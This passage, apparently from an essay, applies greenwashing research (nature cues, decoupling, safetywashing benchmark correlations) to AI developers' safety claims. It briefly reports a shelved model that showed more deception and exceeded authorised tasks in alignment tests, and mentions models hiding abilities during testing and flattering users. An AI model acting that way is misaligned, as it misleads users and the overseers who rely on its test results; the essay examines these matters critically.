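The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered only a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", in July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. For example, if OpenAI had secured a hypothetical 100 units by then and had 1,000 units three years later, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not specify how much the team should receive each year, so it could have kept to the wording by supplying nearly all of the compute at the end.

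Strictly speaking, the pledge may not yet be broken, because its four years run until July 2027 and OpenAI could argue that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts. But people who heard the pledge in 2023 would reasonably have expected the new team to have plenty of computing power, and by Leike's account it did not. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by publishing how much computing power it has spent on alignment since the announcement. Under TerraChoice's scheme the pledge itself was vague, while the charge against the company is that it did not keep it.

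### Lobbying against stated values

The Climate Social Science Network's *Greenwashing Assessment Framework* assesses political spin by whether the organisation has lobbied in contradiction of its claim. The answer is yes or no, with "unknown" allowed because evidence of lobbying can be hard to get. The framework also covers membership of trade associations and other groups that work against the claim.

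The Index makes this comparison for OpenAI, which has publicly called for global institutions that could slow AI development when needed. The reviewers contrast this with its opposition to SB 53, California's law on frontier models, its reversal within a month on legislation in Illinois, and its "connection to super PAC Leading the Future". A super PAC is an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums to influence elections.

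OpenAI explained its position on SB 53 by saying that overlapping state rules would burden developers. In an August 2025 letter to California's governor, it asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

A company can want regulation in general and still oppose a particular bill, for example because it is badly drafted. OpenAI would contradict itself more clearly if it said that all developers should have to publish safety frameworks and then lobbied to remove that requirement from a bill. Greenpeace's definition fits OpenAI fairly well because it requires only that a company talk about its commitments while lobbying against relevant laws. The climate network's question is stricter, and a careful reader might answer "unknown" until someone compared OpenAI's statements with its lobbying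 requests, provision by provision.

Anyone classifying these claims must also decide whose conduct counts as the company's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has personally given money to Leading the Future. At xAI, by contrast, Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, while the company was largely silent on policy. At Google DeepMind, reviewers contrasted the public statements of its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, with Google's political behavior. General Electric's case was simpler because the same company ran both the campaign and the lobbying.

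### A product-level claim that matched conduct

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

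OpenAI says that it holds back models that do not meet its safety requirements, and in this case it did so. The public could see that the model was not released in October, but had to rely on the company for the reason because outsiders could not see the test results. The explanation is still fairly credible, because a company has little to gain from inventing an embarrassing fault in its own model.

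In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone checking whether the company had kept to its standard would want both models' results on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed. A large improvement would suggest that OpenAI had fixed the problem, while similar scores would suggest that it had relaxed the standard.

This episode is compatible with the Index's C for OpenAI, because a company can handle one model well and still have weak governance or an inconsistent record on legislation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any one model performs, so buyers should not use them to choose between models. One Index reviewer raised a related concern about "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

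### Why frameworks belong to both levels

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy, but the company applies it to one model at a time. Rules about who can stop a release or whether outsiders audit the process are company-level. A finding that a particular model falls below a danger threshold is product-level. A promise to pause combines the two, because one model's test result would oblige the whole company to act.

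The distinction between company-level and product-level claims matters when a company changes its safety framework. Suppose a developer writes, "We released this model in accordance with our safety framework." That could be true under both last year's strict version and this year's looser one. AI developers write their own frameworks, whereas LG could not rewrite the Energy Star standard to suit its refrigerators. A reader therefore has to check the product-level claim against the version in force at the time, and then check at the company level how that version differs from earlier ones.

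If a framework lets a developer relax its safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model without them, facts about the developer's own model are not enough to show whether its release complied. An assessor also needs to know what the rival did and how the developer interpreted it.

### Measuring performance without an agreed measure

To place a company on Delmas and Burbano's chart, someone has to decide whether its performance is good or bad. Environmental researchers have had trouble with this too. *Measuring greenwashing* (Bernini, Giuliani and La Rosa, 2023) reviewed empirical studies in business journals from 1990 to 2022 and found no generally accepted method for measuring greenwashing. Few of the studies calculated it, and those that did mainly measured people's perceptions of it.

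A later review, *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing* by Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger, found much more research. It identified 111 studies that measured greenwashing at the company level using existing data such as corporate reports and commercial ratings. Most measure either selective disclosure, in which a company publishes good news and withholds bad news, or a gap between what a company says and what it does. Only nine examine actual incidents of greenwashing, while the rest identify companies that might be doing it.

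The most widely used measure, by Yu and colleagues (2020), subtracts a company's performance score from its disclosure score, after expressing each as a distance from the average of its peers:

> greenwashing score = (disclosure − average disclosure) / spread of disclosure − (performance − average performance) / spread of performance

The "spread" is the standard deviation, which puts the two scores on a common scale. A high result means that a company discloses a lot relative to its performance. Lublóy and colleagues warn that the measure has serious faults, including that it doesn't properly account for differences between industries.

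The results of applying this formula to the Index depend heavily on which grade is used to measure performance. The letter grades are first converted to numbers on the Index's scale. If the grade for information sharing measures disclosure and the grade for current harms measures performance, xAI has the highest greenwashing score of the nine companies, at about 0.8, and OpenAI ties for third with Google DeepMind, at about 0.4. If the grade for existential safety measures performance instead, Meta has the highest score, xAI ties for fourth, and OpenAI has the lowest score, at about −0.4.

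Neither ranking is very reliable. The information-sharing grade measures openness rather than boasting, so a company can rank worse for publishing a frank system card. The grades also come from one panel that relied largely on the same public evidence. But the exercise shows why "poor safety performance" cannot simply replace "poor environmental performance" in the chart. Good results on today's harms do not establish that a company is ready for a much more capable model, and experts disagree about whether current harms or readiness matters more.

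Counting incidents that contradict specific claims is more promising. Lublóy and colleagues recommend more such research on greenwashing, and the 2026 Index added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies responded. But incident counts have their own bias, because a company that looks hard for incidents and reports them will appear worse than one that does neither. They also cannot show whether a company is prepared for a catastrophe that has never happened.

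Another approach is to measure the messages directly. Kubinec and Mahajan (2025), in *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, looked for greenwashing in 11 million social and political advertisements on Meta's platforms. They combined language models and human coders with a statistical method that infers a hidden quantity from many answers, much as an examiner infers ability from a student's answers. This approach would suit AI companies' statements, but someone would still have to assess the companies' conduct separately.

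### Companies that advertise danger

Delmas and Burbano's chart has no row for companies that speak badly of themselves. They reason that advertising one's own poor performance would be counterproductive, so a polluter will either keep quiet or present itself favourably. AI developers, however, often warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe.

Most of these warnings are compatible with that reasoning because they concern the technology or the industry. If a chief executive says that AI could escape human control and that their own company is unusually careful, they are speaking badly of AI and well of the company. Other warnings concern the company's own products, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. These would need a third row in the chart, for negative communication.

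The simplest explanation is that developers believe what they say. Scientists with no model to sell, such as Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the Index panel, give similar warnings. Another panel member, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, thinks the executives are too reassuring. He writes on the Future of Life Institute's website that they are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

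But sincere warnings ought to affect what a company does. In July 2025 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called it "pretty crazy" that companies opposed regulation while saying they were only years from superintelligence (the institute's *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*). The Index similarly criticizes the calls for a pause that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive made in 2026. Each call depended on other companies and countries stopping at the same time, and none defined what would trigger a pause or end it. Anthropic's later decision to delay training unilaterally is better evidence of sincerity, although the delay was short.

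Warnings that a model is dangerous, even accurate ones, can also serve as marketing to customers who will pay for a powerful model. Anthropic said its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The claim alarmed governments and showed security teams what the model could do for them.

A model's apparent danger can also hurt its sales. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026. A company that exaggerated its models' dangers purely to attract customers would risk similar orders. Self-interest can also encourage a company to play down danger. Mistral, which the Index describes as the most dismissive of frontier risk, sells open-weight models, which strict rules on frontier AI could make harder to release. Commercial motives are therefore a reason to check both warnings and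 reassurances, but they don't show which are wrong.

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In December 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for a plan Amodei published the month before. Amodei had proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers, evaluators inside their companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

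Rules like these could protect Anthropic from competition even if nobody intended it. Safety staff and outside evaluators cost money however few customers a company has, so a rich developer can bear the expense more easily than a new one. Anthropic has also already adopted some of what it wants the law to require, so its rivals would have more to change. Mistral expressed a similar worry about concentrated power when it complained to Axios about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else."

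The details of the plan weaken the charge, however. Its duties apply to frontier developers, so a small company far from the frontier would be exempt. The waiting period would probably hurt the leading company most, because its competitors could use those weeks to catch up. The government could also block Anthropic's own training. The plan would look more like capture if it exempted existing models, gave the leading companies control over the testers, or set its thresholds low enough to cover companies that pose little risk.

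Even a plan that did all of this would not show that the warnings behind it were false. Seat belt manufacturers profit from laws that require seat belts, and seat belts still save lives. Someone classifying a developer's statements should separate the warning from any reassurance that comes with it. "This technology could be catastrophic" is a claim about the world that independent scientists can examine, while "We are the ones who can be trusted with it" is a company-level claim that can be checked against the company's record on pledges, lobbying and releases.

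## Deception by wording and deception by presentation

A photograph of a forest behind a car makes no statement that anyone could check, yet it may make the car seem cleaner. Researchers therefore separate claim greenwashing, which misleads through what words and figures state or leave out, from executional greenwashing, which misleads through images, colours, sounds or design without a false statement. ("Execution" is the advertising trade's word for the way an advertisement presents its message.)

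In 1991, Kangun, Carlson and Grove proposed three forms of misleading green claim: outright lies, omissions of important information, and vague or ambiguous claims (Matthes, 2019, *Uncharted Territory in Research on Environmental Advertising*). TerraChoice's sins of fibbing and vagueness match the first and third forms directly, and most of its other sins, such as irrelevance and no proof, are kinds of omission. Three forms are easier to remember than seven sins, but "omission" doesn't specify what is missing.

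Matthes credits Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Russell with introducing the term "executional greenwashing" in 2015. In *The Insidious Power of 'Executional Greenwashing'*, they say that pictures of landscapes, endangered animals or wind turbines may give people a false idea of a brand, whether or not the advertiser intends it.

### Landscapes, birdsong and carbon figures

Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Russell (2014), in *Can Evoking Nature in Advertising Mislead Consumers?*, reported three experiments with French consumers. In the first, advertising that evoked nature misled people about how green a brand was, especially if they knew little about the environmental issues in that product category. The other two tested ways to correct this impression. Adding a raw figure for the product's environmental performance did not lead non-experts to revise their judgment, but adding a traffic-light label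 with the figure eliminated the effect of the nature cues for both experts and non-experts.

The researchers explain the difference between the groups with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion from psychology. In this theory, people who are able and motivated to assess an argument do so, while others rely on surrounding cues such as pictures and music. Most people do not know whether 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre is a lot for a car, but they can judge it using a colour scale, which gives them something to compare the number with.

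The choice of correction came from European law, which requires carmakers to show carbon emissions in their printed advertising. An experiment with 198 consumers suggests this rule can backfire. In *Aux frontières de la publicité mensongère* (2012), Parguel, Benoît-Moreau and Larceneux built a website for an invented car that emitted 155 grams per kilometre, well above the European Commission's target average of 130 for 2012. Participants saw the site alone, with a landscape, or with a landscape and birdsong. The nature cues did not change experts' opinions of the car. Non-experts, who made up 63% of the sample, thought the car was greener when there were more nature cues, but only if they remembered seeing the emissions figure.

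The last part of that result is weaker than it looks, because every participant saw the figure and the researchers could not randomly assign who remembered it. Participants who remembered it may have looked more carefully at the whole page, including the scenery.

Parguel and Benoît-Moreau (2013), in *Counterproductive Environmental Performance Displays*, tested the effect of showing an emissions figure while keeping the scenery the same. They randomly assigned 422 people to see no emissions figure, a figure of 149 grams, a figure of 209 grams, or 149 grams with a coloured scale from A to G. Non-experts who saw no figure gave the brand an average green score of 4.12. Those who remembered seeing 149 grams gave it 5.11, although 149 was worse than the industry's target of 130. In a 2017 talk, *Les biais individuels comme freins à l'adoption d'une consommation plus responsable*, Parguel summed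 up the reasoning behind such scores as the belief that a brand that shows its emissions in its advertising must be proud of them.

Non-experts who remembered the 209-gram figure rated the brand 4.41, not significantly different from the rating without a figure. The misleading effect was therefore clear for a moderately bad figure but uncertain for a very bad one. Experts who remembered 209 grams rated the brand only 2.04.

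The coloured scale lowered non-experts' score by about 0.9 points compared with the figure of 149 grams alone. The paper appears to print the two averages the wrong way round, but its text and regression both show that the score fell. This comparison involved fewer than 100 people, because Parguel and Benoît-Moreau left out anyone who had forgotten or misremembered what they saw. People who forget or misremember the details of an ordinary advertisement would still form an opinion of the car.

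### Results that point the other way

*Comment prévenir le greenwashing ?* (Benoît-Moreau, Parguel and Larceneux, 2008) reports an earlier experiment by members of the same group, which found much less deception. In June 2008, 640 people, representative of the French population, each saw one of eight versions of an advertisement for an invented car. The versions differed in whether the advertisement was green or black, whether its text used the French word for "sustainably" or "simply", and whether it carried an ecological label the carmaker had awarded itself. A note at the bottom gave the car's emissions as 154 grams per kilometre.

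Neither the colour nor the word improved anyone's opinion of the car. Among experts, the green version lowered all five ratings, including the perceived sincerity of the advertisement. Of the three, only the self-awarded label misled non-experts, making them think both the car and its maker were greener. With the eight versions weighted equally, the average score for the car's green image was 4.3 out of 7 without the label and 4.75 with it. The researchers concluded that regulators should concentrate on self-awarded labels and did not need to restrict the colour or the word.

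That conclusion was too broad for the cues they had tested. They acknowledged that a green car was an odd way to suggest nature and might have weakened any favourable effect. The French word also means "lastingly", which is an ordinary description of a car. They measured expertise with a single multiple-choice question about the 130-gram target. They counted the 25% who chose the right answer as experts and the 55% who said they did not know as non-experts. The fifth who chose a wrong answer were in neither group, although people who are confidently wrong might be the easiest to mislead.

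In 2009 the group again advertised an invented car online, this time with better cues. In *L'oiseau rend-il la marque plus écolo ?* (2010), Benoît-Moreau, Larceneux and Parguel report that the slogan "the more ecological car" made non-experts think the car was greener. In a second comparison, it also had this effect on experts. The researchers suggest that the slogan is hard to dispute because a polluting car can still be greener than some others. The slogan is vague in Kangun, Carlson and Grove's sense because it doesn't say which cars the advertised car is greener than.

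Unlike the slogan, landscape and birdsong seemed to lower the car's green image once the researchers adjusted statistically for how pleasant people found the page. But both had also made the page more pleasant, which made the car seem greener, so the adjustment removes one of the main ways birdsong could mislead. Without the adjustment, average scores were higher with birdsong in all four groups the paper lists. Among experts who saw no slogan, for instance, the average was 4.7 with birdsong and 4.1 without, although only 38 people were involved. The landscape made little difference to non-experts' averages and lowered those of experts.

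The traffic-light label is a promising remedy, but the evidence conflicts on whether it works against nature cues. The abstract of *The power of 'executional greenwashing'. Evidence from the automotive sector* describes an experiment in which nature cues misled French consumers whatever their expertise. Environmental performance labels helped only experts, and only when the advertisement contained no nature cues.

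Across these experiments, the self-awarded label and the "more ecological" slogan misled people most consistently, and both resemble statements about the product. The evidence on scenery is more mixed. Nearly all of it comes from one French research group and concerns invented cars.

### Later experiments

*Misleading consumers with green advertising?*, by Schmuck, Matthes and Naderer, extended the research to 486 people in the United States and 300 in Germany. It compared honest, vague and false claims in advertisements with and without a pleasant image of nature. By Matthes's account, people did not recognise the vague claims as greenwashing, even if they knew or cared a lot about the environment. Some results suggested that people with more environmental knowledge could detect false claims. Adding a nature image made readers less critical of those claims.

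A picture that creates no false belief on its own can still do harm by making readers less likely to question a false sentence beside it. Someone who classified the sentence and the picture separately would miss this effect.

Caring about the environment does not seem to protect people from greenwashing, though knowledge sometimes does. *Two interventions for mitigating the harms of greenwashing on consumer perceptions* describes an online experiment in which 2,352 people saw advertisements for fictional companies. They thought companies with greenwashed advertisements had better green credentials than companies without them, and the effect was largest among people who said they were most concerned about the environment. The result concerns greenwashing in general, so it does not show how much the images contributed.

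Sound can also change how people feel about a brand. The Open University's *Greenwashing* reports that upbeat music in radio advertisements made listeners feel better about a fictional electric car and a fictional reusable coffee cup, and more likely to buy them. Sad music, frightening music and silence worked less well. But those products may be greener than the alternatives, and music that makes people like a good product does not necessarily mislead them.

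### Four kinds of greenwashing

A 2020 systematic review combined the distinction between claims and execution with the one between companies and products. The reviewers searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for "greenwashing", "greenwash" and "greenwasher", and got 263 results. After removing duplicates and reading titles and abstracts, they had 149 articles. They narrowed these to 67 by reading introductions and conclusions, then read the 67 in full and found that 42 fully met the criteria.

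Only two of the articles dealt with executional greenwashing, perhaps partly because the search terms would have missed studies of nature images that never used the word "greenwash". Even so, the review's four categories have very unequal support, and most of the research concerns claims about products.

The environmental examples of company-level claims often involve omissions. The Behavioural Insights Team (2023), a company that applies behavioural research to public policy, describes fossil fuel firms that promote cuts in emissions from their offices or car fleets while ignoring the much larger emissions from the fuel they sell. The following table gives an environmental example of each category and an invented AI equivalent.

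| | Environmental example | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| **Company, claim** | An oil company advertises lower emissions from its offices | A developer says "Safety guides everything we do" and gives no details |
| **Company, presentation** | Photographs of forests fill a polluter's sustainability report | A developer's safety page shows scientists at work but describes no tests |
| **Product, claim** | An advertisement calls a polluting car "more ecological" | A developer says a model is "twice as resistant to attack" and omits both success rates |
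| **Product, presentation** | A polluting car's web page plays birdsong | A chatbot displays a shield beside the box where users type |

The two claim categories apply to AI without change, and the earlier examples from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot all fall under them. The presentation categories need more work, because no symbol of AI safety is as widely understood as a green landscape is for the environment. A shield might suggest that the company has tested the model, that it encrypts conversations, or only that the product has a privacy menu. Someone would have to find out what users think the shield means before calling it misleading.

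### Presentation in AI products

To identify a presentation cue, it helps to ask whether the developer could remove it without removing information. The birdsong on the car's web page, for example, could be removed without losing any.

Only part of a system card's scientific look can count as deceptive presentation. If a developer presented the same results in plain text, without the numbered sections and polished charts, and readers then thought the model less safe, the design would have been influencing them. Length is different because a longer card usually contains more results. Critics of system cards have mostly asked for more detail, so anyone who classified length itself as deceptive would penalise the most open developers. It is fairer to object to repetition and padding, since readers would lose no information if they were removed.

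System cards could also lead readers to make the mistake that non-experts made about carbon figures. Suppose a card reports that a model gave useful answers to 12% of test questions about making weapons. A reader who doesn't know whether 12% is high might assume that the developer would not have published a bad result. The number would be accurate and openly disclosed, but the reader would be more reassured than the result justified. The developer could prevent this by printing, alongside the result, an earlier model's score and the score that would have stopped the release.

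Publishing the figure would not help people who never notice it. In the 2009 car experiments, 48% of participants did not remember the emissions information, even though it was quite large on the page, and only 25% remembered the right number. A warning deep in a system card is probably much easier to miss.

Many people see a chatbot's design but will never open its system card. Soft colours and a friendly name may make the chatbot feel safe, much as a pleasant web page made a car seem greener. The design also includes any short warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. If that warning appears in small grey type under every answer, the developer has disclosed the problem, but users may soon stop noticing the warning.

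A humanlike, caring manner is harder to classify because it consists of words, which greenwashing research generally treats as part of claims, while it treats sensory cues as part of execution. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. One version gives the answer directly. Another begins "I'm so glad you asked, because I want you to be okay" and then gives the same answer. The extra sentence contains no claim about how the developer tested the model's medical advice, yet it could lead the user to trust that advice more. For chatbots, it would be better to count words as presentation when they set a tone without stating anything about safety.

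Developers have a good reason to make chatbots kind, since a frightened person may stop asking questions if the replies are cold. Warmth becomes misleading only when it makes people trust a system more than its performance warrants. To show that a chatbot's warmth has this effect, a researcher would need to measure both people's trust and the quality of the answers.

None of the experiments described above tested a claim about AI safety. They concern environmental advertising, and most of them concern cars, so they offer only an analogy for how people read a system card or respond to a chatbot's tone. A direct test would be fairly simple to run:

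1. Take the safety findings for one model and prepare a plain version and a professionally designed version with identical words and numbers.
2. Show each version to randomly chosen people, including some who evaluate AI models for a living.
3. Ask how safe they think the model is and which tasks they would trust it with.
4. Compare the two groups' answers without adjusting for how much people liked the design, because liking the design may be how it misleads them.

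A similar test could compare a warm chatbot with a neutral one that gives the same answers. Including a model with poor results would help in both tests. If the design raised trust in that model as much as in a good one, the developer could not argue that people were merely responding to quality.

### What an AI traffic light would have to measure

A traffic-light label for cars is possible because regulators can express carbon emissions as one number, in grams per kilometre, and compare it with a public target. Experts in the French experiments were people who knew facts such as that target. AI has no equivalent number. Even someone who understands a model's test scores well may be unable to say which score is safe enough, so expertise might protect readers less than it protected car buyers.

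One colour for the whole model would also hide differences between risks, so a label would need a separate light for each important risk. The light for resistance to misuse could depend on how many hours an outside team needs to get past the safeguards, and the light for unauthorised actions on how often the model exceeds its instructions during a fixed set of realistic tasks. Everyone would have to use the same tests, and the testers would need to keep some tasks secret so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

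The colours could compare models with one another or with a fixed limit. If the safest model on sale always got green, the label would help buyers choose but might suggest that the whole category was safe, just as calling cigarettes organic can suggest that smoking is safe. A fixed limit avoids this, but somebody would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. For some dangers, such as a model that hides its abilities during testing, researchers may not have a test reliable enough to justify any colour. The label should show a grey light for these risks, since omitting them would make it look more complete than it is.

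Parguel lists several consumer biases, including a tendency to read a high figure as a large quantity, whatever the unit. "Blocks 99.5% of attacks" and "lets 5 attacks in 1,000 through" describe the same result, but the first could easily sound safer. A label should therefore state results in the same form for every model. It should also carry a date and a version number, because developers often update models after release.

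The AI Safety Index cannot serve as this label because it grades companies, not models. A developer could design a product label much sooner than regulators could agree on one, but it would be awarding the label to itself, as the carmaker did in the experiment with 640 people. The carmaker's label was the only cue that misled non-experts, who rated its credibility 4.4, against 3.9 among experts. Benoît-Moreau and colleagues suggested two remedies that would also suit AI: an official label with criteria that outsiders can verify, or a rule that companies must openly disclose on any self-awarded label that they awarded it themselves.

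## Safety measures that are carried out but miss their aim

A developer can announce a safety measure, carry it out exactly as described, and still give people too favourable an impression because the measure does not achieve its purpose. Comparing the developer's words with its actions will not reveal this. Organisation researchers have studied this problem as decoupling, and some have recently used it to extend the idea of greenwashing.

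### Two kinds of decoupling

Decoupling traditionally means a gap between an organisation's policies and its practices. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) calls this policy-practice decoupling and distinguishes it from means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does not achieve its stated aim.

Suppose an airline promises to offset its emissions by buying carbon credits, each of which stands for one ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. If it never buys the credits, that is policy-practice decoupling, which an auditor would catch by checking the receipts. Means-ends decoupling occurs when the airline buys all the credits but they pay to protect a forest that nobody was going to cut down, and an auditor would not catch this from the receipts.

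Both problems appear in the Erb Institute's *Are companies’ ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?*, which reports researchers' criticisms of corporate climate pledges. The researchers argue that companies focusing on offsets, credits or sustainable fuel technology may in effect be delaying substantive action. They also criticise oil companies that pledged to protect biodiversity and then lobbied to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling, a case closer to policy-practice decoupling.

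Bromley and Powell argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential kind of decoupling. Demands for accountability and transparency push organisations to do what their policies say, but it is often unclear whether the policies work. Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to build ever more complex internal structures, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals.

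AI developers are under similar pressure. California law now requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so ignoring one has become riskier. But a developer can follow its framework fully without making its models much safer. If Bromley and Powell's prediction holds for AI, safety teams will spend more and more time on reviews and reports whose effect on risk nobody knows.

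Policy-practice gaps still occur, though. In April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking its promises to governments. At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had committed to publishing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being transparent about its risk assessments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release, but Google had also promised to publish. Google later reported test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the biology and chemistry results that Reed and colleagues reviewed, so the gap was at least partly a delay.

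Fortune could establish a gap between policy and practice by looking for a document. Establishing means-ends decoupling requires showing what would have happened without the measure, so classifying a claim this way takes much more evidence. Some organisation theorists think the two ideas are too different to belong in one scheme, because policy-practice decoupling is about how organisations win acceptance and means-ends decoupling is about whether their methods work.

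### Type I and Type II greenwashing

Decoupling is not misleading in itself. If an airline said "we buy carbon credits, but we doubt that they reduce emissions", its policy would miss its aim, but the airline would not be greenwashing, because its customers would know that the credits might not work.

Feix, Gruban and De Fauconberg (2024), in *Type I and II Greenwashing*, use means-ends decoupling to extend the usual criticism of what companies say about their social responsibility. Type I greenwashing covers up a failure to carry out a policy, while Type II covers up a policy's failure to achieve its aim. The 2026 version of the paper names three devices for Type II, which the airline could use as follows:

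| Device | How it misleads | The airline's version |
|---|---|---|
| **Means-ends conflation** | Presents carrying out a measure as if that were achieving its aim | "Our climate results: two million credits bought" |
| **Ends blurring** | Leaves the aim unclear or lets it shift, so nobody can show that the measure missed it | "Our credits help to build a better future" |
| **Causal misrepresentation** | Gives a wrong or exaggerated account of what the measure causes | "Every credit cancels a ton of carbon dioxide" |

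Type II suits AI better than Delmas and Burbano's chart in one respect, because it requires only comparing a measure with the developer's stated aim for it, not judging the company's overall safety performance. Of the three devices, ends blurring therefore makes classification hardest, because it removes the aim needed for that comparison.

### Activities and test scores presented as safety

In a February 2025 update on its responsible AI work, Google (2025) gave a "summary of our responsible AI outcomes to date" that included more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety and $120 million for AI education and training. Calling these "outcomes" is a mild case of conflation, because they are activities and do not show whether any product became safer. The figures support well the more modest claim, made in the same update, that Google is an active contributor to the field.

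Developers try to raise a model's score on a safety benchmark to make the model safer. But if the score also rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can raise it by building a bigger model and then report the higher score as progress on safety.

Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this could happen. (Their paper shares its main title with the LessWrong post that proposed the term.) They first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score:

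1. They collected the models' results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They rescaled the results on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because of its units.
3. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
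4. They used each model's position on that combination as its capabilities score.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. All the safety scores were set up so that a higher score meant a safer model.

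| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as organ transplants | 33.2% |
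| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attack text | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The top four safety benchmarks correlated with general ability at least as strongly as the tests of general ability correlated with one another, which was 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were strongly correlated with general ability and with the computing power used in training.

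The most capable models probably did well only partly because the rich companies that build them also spend more on safety training. TruthfulQA had a 69.7% correlation with capability even among base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a helpful chatbot.

The negative correlations matter just as much for judging a developer's claims. In this sample, more capable models tended to avoid misconceptions better but also to flatter users more and know more about biological weapons. A developer that reported only TruthfulQA could cite an accurate score to call such a model safer.

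Sometimes two formulas with the same purpose give opposite results. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 70% sure of each of 100 answers, about 70 of them should be right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The difference comes from the Brier score's two parts:

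> Brier score = calibration error + average of c × (1 − c)

Here c is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, so the first part is 0 and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model that is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.09. The score is much better although calibration hasn't changed. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays much the same.

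Ren and colleagues accuse Google DeepMind of making this kind of mistake with BBQ, a test of social bias. Half of its questions lack the information needed to answer them, so a biased model may fall back on a stereotype. In the other half the answer is in the text, and scores had a correlation of 76.8% with capability. The benchmark's creators meant the second half as a contrast to the first, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety measure. A model that ignored the text in favour of a stereotype would lose marks there too, so the score does measure some bias, but it is a poor basis for saying that a newer model is less biased than a weaker one.

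An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even if scores correlate highly with general capabilities. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine benefit if it repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the cause. But it is a mistake to credit a safety programme with a gain that would have come anyway, or to infer that overall risk has fallen. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, since a test that measured nothing in particular would also have one.

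The exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest because the strongest models in the study, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, are far weaker than current ones. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers measure the correlations again as training methods change, which is easy for anyone who has the scores. A developer can also avoid the problem by comparing two versions of the same model, as Moonshot did when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking material.

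### "Safety filtering" without a stated harm

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "safety filtering in-line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly" when describing how the company prepared its training data. The sentence does not specify which harm the filter should prevent. The filter might remove instructions for making weapons, to make the model harder to misuse; insults and pornography, so that the model offends fewer people; or material that could teach a model to evade human control, to guard against catastrophe.

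A safety filter can have different aims, and each aim needs its own test. If a company doesn't state the filter's aim, a good result on any of these tests can make the filter look successful, and the company can dismiss a bad result as irrelevant. For example, if the model helped someone make a weapon, the company could reply that the filter was meant to block offensive language.

There is no sign that Google has used the sentence in this way. It is a weak example of greenwashing because it is a brief technical description that most customers will never read. Google's much longer report on Gemini 4 Argon is harder to misread in this respect, because Google assesses misuse and loss of control separately and describes the threats it has in mind for each.

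A developer can also leave out an aim. In November, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on LessWrong, that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap had no goal for alignment. Anthropic describes the roadmap as covering "some of our highest-priority goals", so it may have an alignment goal that the roadmap leaves out. But readers cannot use the roadmap to judge whether Anthropic's alignment work is succeeding.

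### Google's penalty for shortcuts

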